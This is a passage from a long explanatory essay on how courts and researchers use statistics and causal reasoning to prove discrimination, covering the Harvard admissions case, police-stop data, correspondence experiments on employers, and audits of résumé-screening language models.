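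The alumni ratings support the same conclusion. Alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants, gave Asian American and white applicants high personal ratings about equally often. Arcidiacono and colleagues also report that a similar model for the University of North Carolina showed no difference between the two groups' personal ratings. Neither comparison is conclusive, because alumni do not read the whole file and North Carolina has different applicants.

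The recommendation letters support Card's position. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong ratings from teachers and counsellors, compared with 37% of Asian American applicants. The letters were among the most important inputs to the personal rating. Teachers may have been biased, but Burroughs held that Harvard was not responsible for any such bias.

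Card also tried to remove the alleged bias without dropping the rating. He replaced each applicant's personal, academic and extracurricular ratings with those that Arcidiacono's models would predict if race had no effect, and still found no significant penalty. But this also lowered Asian American applicants' academic and extracurricular ratings. Keane and colleagues point out that both experts attributed those better ratings to real achievements. Adjusting them as if they reflected bias discarded legitimate information in the applicants' favour.

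Burroughs concluded that the difference in personal ratings had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained". She thought implicit bias might have had a slight effect, but that most of the difference probably came from recommendations, high school experiences and other things outside the admissions office. This is the mixed version of the promotion example. If both graphs are partly right, including the rating hides some discrimination and excluding it may show discrimination that didn't occur, so it was sensible to look at both results.

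### Athletes, legacies and the other controls

The special-category applicants made up about 30% of the admitted class, and Harvard accepted 43.6% of them, compared with 5.5% of everyone else. Arcidiacono did not think Harvard penalised Asian Americans in these categories. He left these applicants out of his analysis because coaches spoke up for the athletes and the dean personally reviewed many of the other files.

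Card replied that these applicants went through the same process and competed for the same places. He also asked why Harvard would discriminate against only some Asian Americans. Burroughs agreed and thought that removing the people least likely to have suffered discrimination would distort the results.

This reasoning is not entirely convincing. An employer biased against a group may well make an exception for a member who is the chairman's niece, and more than 97% of Asian American applicants were outside the special categories.

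For the same reason, including the special categories in the average makes little difference by itself. A penalty of 1 point for 97% of people and none for the rest averages 0.97 points. Applicants in the special categories matter because they account for so many of the admissions used to fit the model. If grades count for less when the applicant is a legacy, a model that assumes one weight for everybody will get the weight wrong for typical applicants. Including the special categories is therefore safe only if the model allows for such differences.

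Adding all the special categories except athletes hardly changed the result in Arcidiacono's own model. The admission rate he estimated for typical Asian Americans if there were no penalty fell from 6.2% to 6.1%. Card's model was more sensitive. In *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono*, Arcidiacono (2018) started with a version of it that combined all six years and removed the special categories. Any one of three further changes then produced a significant penalty: dropping the personal rating, dropping parents' occupations, or letting the effect of race vary with disadvantage.

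Nobody claimed that Harvard's bias had shaped parents' occupations, but Arcidiacono distrusted the records of them because the number of parents in some categories changed sharply from year to year. Many parents listed in low-skilled jobs one year would probably have counted as self-employed the next. Burroughs decided that Card's use of a separate model for each year dealt with this well enough, and that leaving occupation out would exaggerate the effect of race.

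Because of these other choices, the personal rating accounts for only part of the disagreement. Even with the rating included, Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate a penalty of 0.54 percentage points, which implies that the admission rate would be 10% higher without the penalty. They consider this a plausible lower bound, but Card's estimate was lower.

### What the courts decided

Burroughs relied on Card's model, with Arcidiacono's allowance for disadvantage, and considered the results with and without the personal rating. In both versions, being Asian American had a negative effect on the chance of admission of well below one percentage point, and the effect was statistically significant only without the rating. She ruled for Harvard because the statistics did not show an intention to discriminate, the admissions officers had credibly denied using race in the personal rating, and she could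 not identify any individual applicant who had suffered discrimination.

Burroughs described the possible effect as very slight. It is slight in percentage points, but Harvard admitted only about one typical applicant in twenty, so even half a percentage point would be a tenth of an applicant's chance of admission. She also found that nobody in the admissions office had noticed any such effect. This is weak evidence that there was none, because no officer could see a difference of that size without adding up thousands of decisions, but it is better evidence that the officers did not intend one.

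Economists did not settle the matter for the courts either. Keane and colleagues supported Arcidiacono's approach, while the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) described Card's analyses to the appeals court as methodologically sound.

In November 2020, the First Circuit upheld the finding of no discrimination against Asian Americans (Harvard Gazette, *Appeals court finds for Harvard in admissions case*, 2020). It found no error in Burroughs's analysis (ABA Journal, *1st Circuit upholds Harvard's use of race in admissions*). An appeals court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong, so the ruling does not mean that the First Circuit would have chosen Card's model itself.

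In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard by six votes to two, but it barely addressed the experts' main dispute. The majority objected to the preferences that Harvard openly gave some applicants because of race. It held that the university's goals were too vague for a court to measure and that the program relied on stereotypes, used race against some applicants, and had no clear end date.

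The Court did use some statistics to show that race counted against some people. Chief Justice John Roberts cited the First Circuit's finding that Harvard's consideration of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. This figure measured the effect of Harvard's open racial preferences, mainly for Black and Hispanic applicants, and did not come from comparing Asian American applicants with similar white ones.

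Both experts accepted that those preferences were substantial. Burroughs had found that removing them and changing nothing else would reduce the Black share of Harvard's students from about 14% to 6%, and the Hispanic share from 14% to 9%. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the personal rating was biased, and its ruling does not show that Arcidiacono was right about it.

### Records that begin with a police stop

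An analyst can also hold something constant unintentionally by using records that include only some people. Harvard's data covered only applicants. Card noted that Asian American students apply to selective universities at higher rates than other students with similar academic qualifications, so applicants from different groups may differ even if the wider populations do not. The problem is worse in police records, because the police decide who appears in them.

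Researchers often use records of stops to find out whether officers are more likely to use force against Black people. If officers also discriminate when they choose whom to stop, comparing the people they stopped can give very misleading results. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo analysed this problem in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020).

Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 100 people are doing something that looks dangerous and 200 are doing something trivial, such as jaywalking. The officers stop everyone whose behavior looks dangerous, but of the people doing something trivial, they stop only those who are Black.

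| People stopped | Number | Officers used force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, dangerous situation | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **White, all stops** | **100** | **20** | **20%** |
| Black, dangerous situation | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black, trivial situation | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| **Black, all stops** | **300** | **60** | **20%** |

The officers used force against three times as many Black people as people in the other group, and did so more often in equally dangerous situations. But if the records do not show how dangerous each situation looked, the officers appear even-handed, because they used force in 20% of stops for both groups. The needless stops added many low-risk encounters to the Black total, which lowered the rate of force for that group.

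In this example, race and behaviour were unrelated among people on the street but related among those stopped, because a white person had to look dangerous to be stopped and a Black person did not. Knox and colleagues show that analysts generally cannot correct for this without strong assumptions, since police departments rarely record the people officers saw but did not stop. They reanalysed stops in New York City and found that the usual method could severely understate discrimination.

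Johann Gaebler and colleagues are more hopeful in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022). They separate the arrest from the later charging decision and ask only whether the prosecutor would have made a different charging decision if the prosecutor had believed that the arrested person was of another race. An analyst can estimate this effect even if the arrests were biased, provided that arrested people of different races with the same recorded details are otherwise comparable when the prosecutor decides.

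The two questions can have very different answers. In the stop example, suppose officers would have used force against 10% of white people if they had stopped them for trivial reasons. Of the 60 Black people who experienced force, 40 would have avoided it if officers had treated them as white from the start. These 40 include 10 people in dangerous situations and all 30 in trivial ones, whom officers would not have stopped. If officers had still made the stops and only the decision to use force had been unbiased, 20 would have avoided it.

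Even the narrower figure of 20 may be impossible to estimate. With records that described the danger, an analyst could estimate the bias in dangerous situations, which accounts for 10 of the 20. The other 10 would remain unknown because the officers stopped no white people for trivial reasons, so there is no white comparison group for those stops.

The method of Gaebler and colleagues is better suited to studying decisions by prosecutors than by police officers. A prosecutor decides largely from a written file, which a researcher may also be able to read. An officer who stops someone and uses force moments later may react to a gesture or tone of voice that is never recorded. Knox and colleagues doubt that the comparability this method requires is plausible when the earlier decision was biased.

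The choice between the two questions also depends on whose conduct is at issue. If a police report exaggerates what a Black suspect did, a prosecutor who takes it at face value has not necessarily treated that person differently because of race. It is therefore reasonable to hold the report constant in a claim about the prosecutor's decision, but in a claim about the police the report is a tainted variable. Burroughs reasoned similarly when she did not hold Harvard responsible for biased teachers.

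An employer that makes both the hiring and the promotion decisions has less of an excuse. Suppose it hires members of group B only if they are exceptional, then promotes A and B employees at the same rate. Its staff records would show no gap in promotion rates, even though the B employees deserved promotion more often. A claimant would need the hiring records to discover that B applicants had faced a higher standard.

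## Can race or sex be treated as a cause at all?

Many of the calculations so far estimate how an employer, a university or a police officer would have treated the same people if they had belonged to another group. Some statisticians object that this question has no answer, because nobody can change a person's race or sex without making them a different person.

### The manipulation objection

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland objected to treating race or sex as a cause, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains that the potential outcomes framework defines an effect as the difference between what happens to someone with a treatment and without it. Each person must therefore be able to receive the treatment or go without it. A patient can take a drug or not, but nobody can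 assign a race to a job applicant. On this view, saying that race caused a rejection can only mean that race and rejection are associated.

Timing makes the problem worse because people have a race and a sex from birth, so their schooling, speech and work history come later and may partly result from them. Kohler-Hausmann's example is a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and walks around New York, where a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. The make-up changes what the shopkeeper sees, but it doesn't produce an Eddie Murphy who grew up white, who might have differed in almost everything else.

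The economist James Heckman replies that Holland confuses a practical obstacle with a conceptual one, since an effect can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. Structural causal models likewise define effects without requiring that anyone be able to measure them. In the equations for the invented employer, group can be set to A either from the start or only in the employer's perception. A disparate treatment claim needs only the second change, which does not require anyone to have lived a different life.

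### The decision-maker's perception as the treatment

James Greiner, a law professor and statistician, and Donald Rubin, one of the founders of the potential outcomes framework, built their answer on that difference. As Kohler-Hausmann describes it, they apply the treatment to the decision-maker instead of the applicant. A manager can read an application believing that it comes from a man or from a woman, and a researcher can sometimes control which.

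This also determines when treatment occurs. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, presumes that it occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or sex. Anything already settled by then, such as an applicant's years of education, is a "covariate", which the analyst should hold constant. Anything the perception may have changed, such as a tainted rating, is an "intermediate outcome", which the analyst should usually leave out.

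Greiner (2006) wrote in the blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V* that "entire lawsuits sometimes turn on" this distinction. The Justice Department's case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, partly did. Its expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected a driver's chance of a citation or arrest after the stop. In 2015 the judge rejected this evidence, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. But a deputy had already seen the driver by then, and a hostile deputy may provoke bad behaviour or exaggerate it. The judge's stronger objection was that the forms did not show the seriousness of the original traffic offence, which did not depend on what happened after the stop.

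The timing rule also changes how an analyst should study death sentences. If a victim's race affects which defendants a jury convicts of capital murder, an analyst who compares convicted defendants can mistake that effect for bias in sentencing. Greiner would compare only cases in which the jury would have convicted regardless of the victim's race, which requires estimating some verdicts that nobody observed.

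The rule is less helpful when the decision-maker has always known a person's race or sex. A supervisor learns an employee's sex when they first meet, so every later rating is an intermediate outcome. Kohler-Hausmann points out that police commanders who decide where to send officers already know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, which leaves no earlier moment to start from.

The rule also can't make up for missing data. It is a reason not to hold Harvard's personal rating constant, but neither expert could directly include the essays that partly determined that rating.

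Greiner and Rubin's answer largely resolves Holland's objection for a court applying the but-for test, because the court has to decide what this employer would have done if it had perceived the applicant differently. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their answer depends on a willingness to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events, such as the segregated schooling that left an applicant less qualified. That limit on responsibility suits a disparate treatment claim. In a disparate impact claim, the relevant change is to the employer's practice, so Holland's objection doesn't arise.

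### The dispute over regression

Greiner's 2008 article urged courts to stop relying on regression the way experts then used it. An expert would typically report one coefficient for sex, which assumes that being a woman affects a senior manager's pay the same as a filing clerk's. Regression also depends on having the right formula when the two groups have little in common. If most of a firm's men have 20 years of experience and most of its women have five, the expert has to rely on the formula to estimate what a woman with 20 years would earn.

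In Greiner's alternative, the expert first finds men and women with similar covariates and sets aside those who have no counterpart, without looking at anyone's salary. The expert compares salaries only after this step. Every statistical analysis requires judgement, and an expert who can't see the results will find it harder to make choices that favour the client.

In *Statistics is a Plural Word*, Willborn and Paetzold (2009) defended existing practice. According to Greiner's reply, they agreed that experts should define the effect they are measuring, but thought that the adversarial process and the usual checks on regression models were enough to control bias. They objected that setting employees aside creates "a hypothetical set of data that is not the actual set of data". They also called separating covariates from intermediate outcomes a "complex and uncertain task", because an employer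 may value education differently once it knows an employee's sex. Greiner answered that education and the value placed on it are separate variables, and that only the second is an intermediate outcome.

Greiner is right about that, and about the need to say what a coefficient means before calculating it. But the two methods are closer than the argument suggests, since an expert can match employees and then run a regression on them. Hiding the outcomes is also an incomplete safeguard. Harvard's expert could have guessed, without seeing any admission decisions, that leaving out the personal rating would help the other side.

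Willborn and Paetzold also noted that but-for cause is not the only legal test. Greiner replied that this rarely matters to a statistician, because a bad reason that affects many decisions will usually look like a but-for cause in the data. It still matters to individual claimants, who have to show that the bad reason changed the decision about them.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Kohler-Hausmann thinks Greiner and Rubin solved the wrong problem. Their approach assumes that a decision-maker can perceive two candidates who are identical except for race. She starts from the constructivist theory that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices created racial categories, and that skin colour is only a sign of the category. If those social facts make race what it is, equalising the candidates' schooling, neighbourhood and wealth removes most of the racial difference between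 them.

Suppose a researcher tries to give a Black and a white candidate equal education by giving both a high school diploma. Segregation has produced large differences in the average quality of schools, so an employer may not value the two diplomas equally. The researcher could say that both candidates attended a well-known, mostly white school, but that may lead the employer to make other assumptions about the Black candidate. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials in a racially stratified society.

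If a researcher somehow cancelled every such assumption, the employer could react only to skin colour, as someone might dislike freckles, a dislike the law has no special reason to forbid. The law forbids racial discrimination because of what racial categories mean and how people have used them. Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "coward" that both describe and judge. Calling an act discriminatory means saying that it wrongly relies on or reinforces some part of a social category.

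The same argument applies to sex. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job wearing identical skirts, and the employer prefers the woman. Whether this is discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear, and the skirts being identical doesn't settle that.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that statistics and experiments can be good evidence, but only because people already agree that candidates with certain credentials deserve equal treatment. The danger is that a court will demand comparable people without deciding which differences matter, and so can always ask for one more similarity. In 18 New York cases, for example, federal drug agents had run stings to catch people willing to rob drug dealers, and none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose how it chose its targets, partly because the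 defendants had not identified a white person with a suitable criminal record who had told an informant about robbing dealers and whom the agents had then left alone. Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in one of the cases.

This is a powerful criticism of how courts choose comparisons, but it does not show that counterfactuals are useless for defining discrimination. A but-for comparison doesn't have to exclude the effects of stereotypes. When partners at Price Waterhouse complained that Ann Hopkins was harsh, a court could ask whether they would have minded the same conduct from a man. This comparison holds the conduct constant but lets everything the partners associated with women change. Similarly, if an employer discounts a diploma because the candidate is Black, the discount is part of the effect of perceived race.

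Kohler-Hausmann's own definition would be hard for a judge to apply. It requires a theory of what the racial categories are and a theory of what is fair, and the article deliberately leaves both open. A trial judge also has to follow the Supreme Court, which has read several statutes as requiring but-for cause. The argument is more useful to a judge deciding whether two people were "similarly situated", because the law already leaves room for judgement on that question.

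### Two arrest files

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that disparate treatment means an outcome caused by race, then asks what a decision-maker perceives when perceiving race. In one psychological study it cites, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes. Perceptions of race and other traits therefore shape each other.

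Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of a Black arrestee and a white arrestee. Both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect an arrestee there to be Black and be surprised by a white one, so the same arrest location doesn't make the files equivalent. Prior arrests raise the same difficulty. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is more surprising in the Black arrestee's file.

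Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to the charging study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the finding can't show whether prosecutors discriminated until someone decides how prosecutors ought to read the files.

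Suppose police arrest Black people for one in five of the minor offences they commit and white people for one in ten. Two prior arrests then suggest that a Black person has committed roughly 10 offences and a white person roughly 20. Charging both at the same rate treats equal records equally, but a prosecutor who charges the white person more often may be trying to treat equal conduct equally.

The but-for test favours the first prosecutor, because the second would decide the same file differently if the arrestee were of another race. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the Supreme Court rejected reasoning about sex that was similar to the second prosecutor's. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that this is a moral choice, but the law has largely made it.

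Their argument also implies that a comparison should hold constant what the decision-maker knew and let what they assumed from race vary. Researchers commonly make the mistake of holding both constant. Studies have found that names associated with Black people affect what readers assume about income and criminal records, so a researcher who adds a clean record to every application may make the racial gap disappear. That result would not help an employer whose application form never asked about convictions and which rejected a Black applicant because it assumed there were some.

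### Leavitt's family of effects

In *Which Effect of Race?* (July 2026), Leavitt rejects a premise that the two sides share: that a causal effect of race must hold all else equal. A prosecutor could read either the file of a Black person arrested in Brownsville or the file of a white person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. The difference between the prosecutor's responses to the two files is a well-defined effect, even though the files differ in more than race. Researchers can also combine any race with any address, because racial membership depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is still white, though their presence there may be unexpected.

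In symbols, each effect has the form *y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*′). Here *y* is the decision-maker's response, 1 and 0 are the two races, and *v* and *v*′ are the other contents of the two files. Leavitt describes a family of such effects:

- The all-else-equal effect gives both files the same other contents, so *v* = *v*′.
- The within-race effect gives each race its own typical mix of contents.
- A mixed effect holds some contents constant and lets others vary with race. A study of police force might hold constant whether people carried a weapon, but not their clothes or neighbourhood.

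For the invented employer, the all-else-equal effect is 10 points. The within-race effect is 19 points, the same as the raw gap, because it keeps each group's own share of certificates. Leavitt shows that an experiment that randomly assigns files to decision-makers can estimate every effect in the family if it includes all the relevant combinations. A study can therefore be rigorous without estimating the all-else-equal effect.

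The choice can reverse a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment by Zárate and colleagues in which Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a politician's speech. The researchers called the politician either Josh Martin, "who is White", or Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The researchers combined listeners' answers about trust, liking, voting and feeling represented into a rating from 0 to 1.

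Leavitt concentrated on the Spanish versions and weighted them by how real candidates for the US House of Representatives had spoken in Spanish-language advertisements.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

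If both candidates have the same mix of accents, the Hispanic candidate's advantage is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. This all-else-equal effect shows no preference for a candidate of the listeners' own ethnicity. If each candidate has the accents typical of their group, the averages are about 0.60 for the Hispanic candidate and 0.50 for the Anglo one. The difference, called the within-race effect, is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15.

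Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward a Hispanic candidate, provided the candidate speaks as Hispanic candidates usually do. But listeners preferred the native accent by about the same amount whoever was speaking, and people who cared only about accent would have produced the same 0.10. If these were an employer's ratings of job applicants, the within-race effect would not prove disparate treatment, because it would look more like the invented employer's preference for certificates.

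The lack of preference in the all-else-equal comparison is also specific to the Spanish speeches. When the speech was in English, changing only the name and the racial label raised the ratings. Leavitt estimates that they rose by 0.14 among listeners whose perception of the candidate's race depended on the name and label.

Other results from the experiment support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception. When the speech was in English, 8% of listeners thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic, although the researchers had told them he was white. When he spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% did.

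### What evidence cannot settle

A court that follows *Bostock* will usually want an all-else-equal effect, but it still has to decide what counts as a single change. Leavitt's mixed effects offer a way to state that decision openly. An expert could hold constant the facts the law allows an employer to consider, let the others vary with race, and show how the result changes if the judge chooses different facts to hold constant. A challenge to the employer's use of the facts held constant would belong in a disparate impact claim.

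Experiments and surveys can show what people assume when they read a name, and whether a decision changes when the race listed on a file changes. They can't show whether an accent or a neighbourhood is part of what race is or only correlated with it. They also can't show which differences between people justify different treatment.

They also can't show the order of someone's thoughts. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as markedly more foreign than typical white names. A listener might conclude from the name that the candidate is Hispanic and then assume that he is foreign, in which case the assumption is part of the effect of perceived ethnicity. Or the name might suggest both at once. Leavitt argues that no data can distinguish between these possibilities, because the sequence occurs in the listener's head. An employer that rejected Josué could therefore say that it had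 reacted to a foreign-sounding name rather than to his ethnicity, and a court would have to decide whether the law recognises the difference.

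## What can experiments on employers, lenders and algorithms prove?

Most statistical evidence of discrimination comes from past decisions, so the other side can object that the two groups differed in some way that nobody recorded. An experiment can meet this objection because the investigator decides what the employer, landlord or lender sees.

### Testers and invented applicants

In a paired test, two people with similar qualifications, for example one Black and one white, approach the same employer or landlord and record what happens. One tester may be more charming, and both know what the test is for. Researchers avoid these problems in a correspondence study by sending written applications from fictitious applicants. European lawyers usually call these experiments situation testing.

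Correspondence studies often signal race through names. If a computer decides at random which of two résumés gets the Black name, the stronger résumé is equally likely to carry either name. In a causal graph, random assignment deletes every arrow that points into perceived race, so nothing can confound its effect on employers' responses. Across enough applications, a gap in responses too large to be due to chance must come from how employers reacted to the names.

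An applicant's name can suggest things besides race, such as how rich their parents are. Kline, Rose and Walters checked for this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) by comparing how often employers responded to different names within each race and sex. They found no significant differences.

### Can a tester sue?

US courts accept tests most readily in housing cases. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester said a company had falsely told her it had no flats available. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she never intended to rent one, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. Title VII has no such provision, and Kline and colleagues say the legal position of organisations that test employers is unresolved.

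A genuine applicant can avoid the problem by running the test. In *EEOC v. Target Corp.* (2006), a Black woman who had not gotten an interview sent Target a weaker résumé under a name that sounded white, and Target agreed to an interview. The Seventh Circuit reversed a ruling that had ended the EEOC's case without a trial. The EEOC can also open a Title VII case without a victim's complaint, so it could use a test to decide whom to investigate.

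France goes further, and since 2006 its criminal code has expressly allowed a conviction for discrimination even if the victim applied only to prove that it was happening. In *Kratzer* (2016), by contrast, the EU Court of Justice held that someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation is not seeking employment, and so falls outside the equality directives. But in *Feryn* (2008), which concerned a Belgian employer's public statement that it would not hire immigrants, the same court held that direct discrimination can exist without an identifiable complainant. An equality body with the power to sue could therefore offer test results as facts that shift the burden of proof.

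### 108 large companies

Kline and colleagues sent about 84,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers between 2019 and 2021. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications to each vacancy. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. They also randomly varied the applicants' sex, age and other characteristics.

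Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days, and 23.0% of those with Black names. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

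Testing 108 companies separately would wrongly flag some of them, so Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of mistakes among the companies they flagged to 5%. They flagged 23 companies for discriminating against applicants with Black names, probably about one of them by mistake. At least a fifth of the vacancies at those 23 companies involved discrimination.

This is good evidence of disparate treatment, since the employer's perception of race changed its response, and the reason hardly matters. As in the *Manhart* pension case, the employer could not defend itself by citing a belief about group averages. The results could also be used in the first phase of a pattern-or-practice case like *Teamsters*. A company could reply that discrimination in a fifth of its vacancies might reflect some biased local managers and not a company practice. But a fifth is the minimum, and Kline and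 colleagues point out that it typically means discrimination in at least 25 counties. They are unsure whether such a study could win a case alone. The study covers only the first contact with entry-level applicants, so a company that shows no discrimination there may still discriminate at interview.

The averages also cannot prove an individual claim. If an application with a Black name got no response, the probability that a white name would have got one (the probability of necessity) is between 2.1/77 = 3% and 25.1/77 = 33%. Random assignment removes the doubt about confounding but still leaves this range, all of which is below 50%.

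### The probability that one job discriminates

A regulator may want to know whether an employer discriminated when filling a particular vacancy. Suppose the employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two with white names. An employer that ignored race and called back two of the four would choose that pair one time in six, so the result by itself is weak evidence of discrimination.

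In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) learn more by combining the results for many jobs. Suppose that employers call back two of the four applicants for each of 120 jobs.

| Called back | Expected if all 120 ignored race | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both white applicants | 20 | 50 |
| One of each | 80 | 60 |
| Both Black applicants | 20 | 10 |

Jobs that ignore race should call back both Black applicants, one applicant of each race, or both white applicants in the ratio 1:4:1. Only 10 jobs called back both Black applicants, so at most 60 ignore race, and about 10 of those would have called back both white applicants by chance. Therefore, at least 40 of the 50 jobs that called back only white applicants, or 80%, discriminate.

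The calculation assumes that each response is independent of the others. This assumption would fail if employers called the first suitable applicant and ignored the rest. Kline and Walters looked for such patterns in earlier experiments and found no sign of them, though they expect the assumption to fail if a job receives many more applications.

They applied a more elaborate version to an experiment by Nunley and colleagues on 2,305 vacancies for recent graduates. They estimate that at least 85% of the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black one discriminated against Black applicants. They also fitted a simpler model, in which an employer either ignores race or lowers every Black applicant's odds of a callback by the same proportion. Under that model, an estimated 17% of all jobs discriminate, and the probability that a job with the same callbacks discriminates is only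 62%. Because 62% is below the supposed minimum of 85%, sampling error or the model's assumptions must have distorted at least one of the estimates, and an employer's expert would be sure to raise this in court.

Both figures exceed 50%, so on either one the job is more likely than not to discriminate. A conventional significance test does not ensure this. With four applications per job, a regulator who accepted a 1% risk of accusing each innocent employer would accuse some whose probability of discriminating was only about 33%, and most of those accusations would be wrong. Kline and Walters use "reasonable doubt" in their title to refer to a rule under which a regulator investigates when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, not to the criminal standard of proof.

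A court might still hesitate, because much of the 62% comes from data on other employers. In the simpler model, the callbacks multiply the odds of discrimination by about eight, from 17:83 to 62:38. In an industry where employers discriminated in filling only 5% of jobs, the same four responses would give a probability of about 30%. In *McCleskey*, the Supreme Court resisted a similar inference from other people's cases. A claimant who proved discrimination would also have to address the possibility that they would have been rejected anyway.

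Sending more applications to each job makes the result depend less on how other employers behave. With five pairs of applications per job and a threshold of 80%, Kline and Walters calculate that a regulator would catch about 7.5% of discriminating jobs and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the rest. This would help the regulator choose targets, but it would miss most discriminating jobs.

### Running the same case again

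An investigator with access to a program can change one input and run the same case again, as in Chockler and Halpern's test. If software made the invented employer's decisions and always gave the same answer to the same application, the investigator could find out which rejected B applicants with certificates would have been hired as members of A, instead of having only a range of 17% to 83%. If the output varies from run to run, as a language model's can, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare the averages.

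*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US enforcement actions and complaints, and lists tests using profiles that differ only in a protected trait among the methods claimants use. Regulators also use other methods. When people complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator ran a regression on the lending decisions and reviewed the complainants' files. It found no unlawful discrimination, partly because the bank could cite factors such as credit score and debt for each decision. Such an explanation is weaker evidence than rerunning the decision with only the applicant's sex changed, because a bank can have a real reason for refusing a woman and still have accepted a man with the same debts.

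Changing one field is a weak test if other fields reveal the same information. Suppose a résumé says that Emma captained the women's hockey team and took two years off after having a child. If an investigator changes only the name to James, the résumé given to the program still mentions the women's team. It seems obvious that the team should be changed too. It is harder to decide whether to change the career break, because it may be a sign of the applicant's sex, a relevant gap in experience, or both.

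### Clara, Mike and Vincent

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing whom to compare with a claimant. In its example, a university decides on tenure by counting publications. It denies tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and to Mike, who also has 12, but grants it to Vincent, who has 18.

Mike is the *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator, and Clara has no claim when compared with him. But research on academic careers has found that motherhood reduces how much women publish. If Clara would have written 18 papers as a man, Vincent is the better match. He is the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, who differs from Clara in sex and in whatever her sex has changed.

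Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both on the records of 21,790 US law school applicants. They invented an admissions rule that used only grades and test scores. For the first comparison, they took each non-white applicant and found the 100 white and 100 non-white applicants with the most similar scores. They counted a case of discrimination if the rule rejected significantly more of the non-white group. For the second, they used a causal model to estimate the scores the applicant would have had if white, and chose the 100 white applicants whose scores were closest to those estimates.

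The first method found 64 cases of race discrimination and the second found 400. Yet the rule never used race, so a white applicant with identical scores would always have got the same decision. The 64 cases must come from chance or inexact matching. The 400 come from the model's assumption that race had lowered the applicants' scores before they applied, so they do not show that the school treated anyone differently because of race.

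The choice of comparator therefore depends largely on the type of claim. For disparate treatment, Mike is usually the right comparator, because the university is answerable for how it reacted to Clara and not for how parents divide childcare. Vincent's 18 papers also depend on an average penalty for mothers, which may not describe Clara. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that Vincent fits the aim of EU law, which they see as changing unequal conditions as well as treating like cases alike, though they do not claim that he is always the better choice. Even under EU law, Clara might not need Vincent, because she could bring an indirect discrimination claim against the practice of counting papers without allowing for parental leave. She would then compare how many women and men the practice excludes.

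### Language models that screen résumés

To learn how a screening program would affect real applicants, an auditor needs résumés that differ as real applicants' do. Swapping names on identical résumés removes those differences. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) therefore uses US population statistics to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations. Age, race, sex, education and state of residence follow a national survey, years of experience come from a model based on a long-running household study, and names follow official records.

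Yu and colleagues asked language models to score each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job. Some models read text, while others read an image of the résumé, with or without an artificial photograph. They then estimated path-specific effects, which measure how much sex or race affects the score along a chosen route. One route ran through education and experience, and another through name and state. The combinations of model, occupation, format and characteristic produced 120 cases.

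- In 53 cases, both routes had a significant effect.
- In 6 cases, the direct and indirect effects were significant but roughly cancelled out, so the total effect was close to zero.
- In 6 cases, the only significant effect ran through qualifications, and in another 6 it ran only through name and state.
- In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, there was a significant direct effect, although the résumés never stated race or sex.

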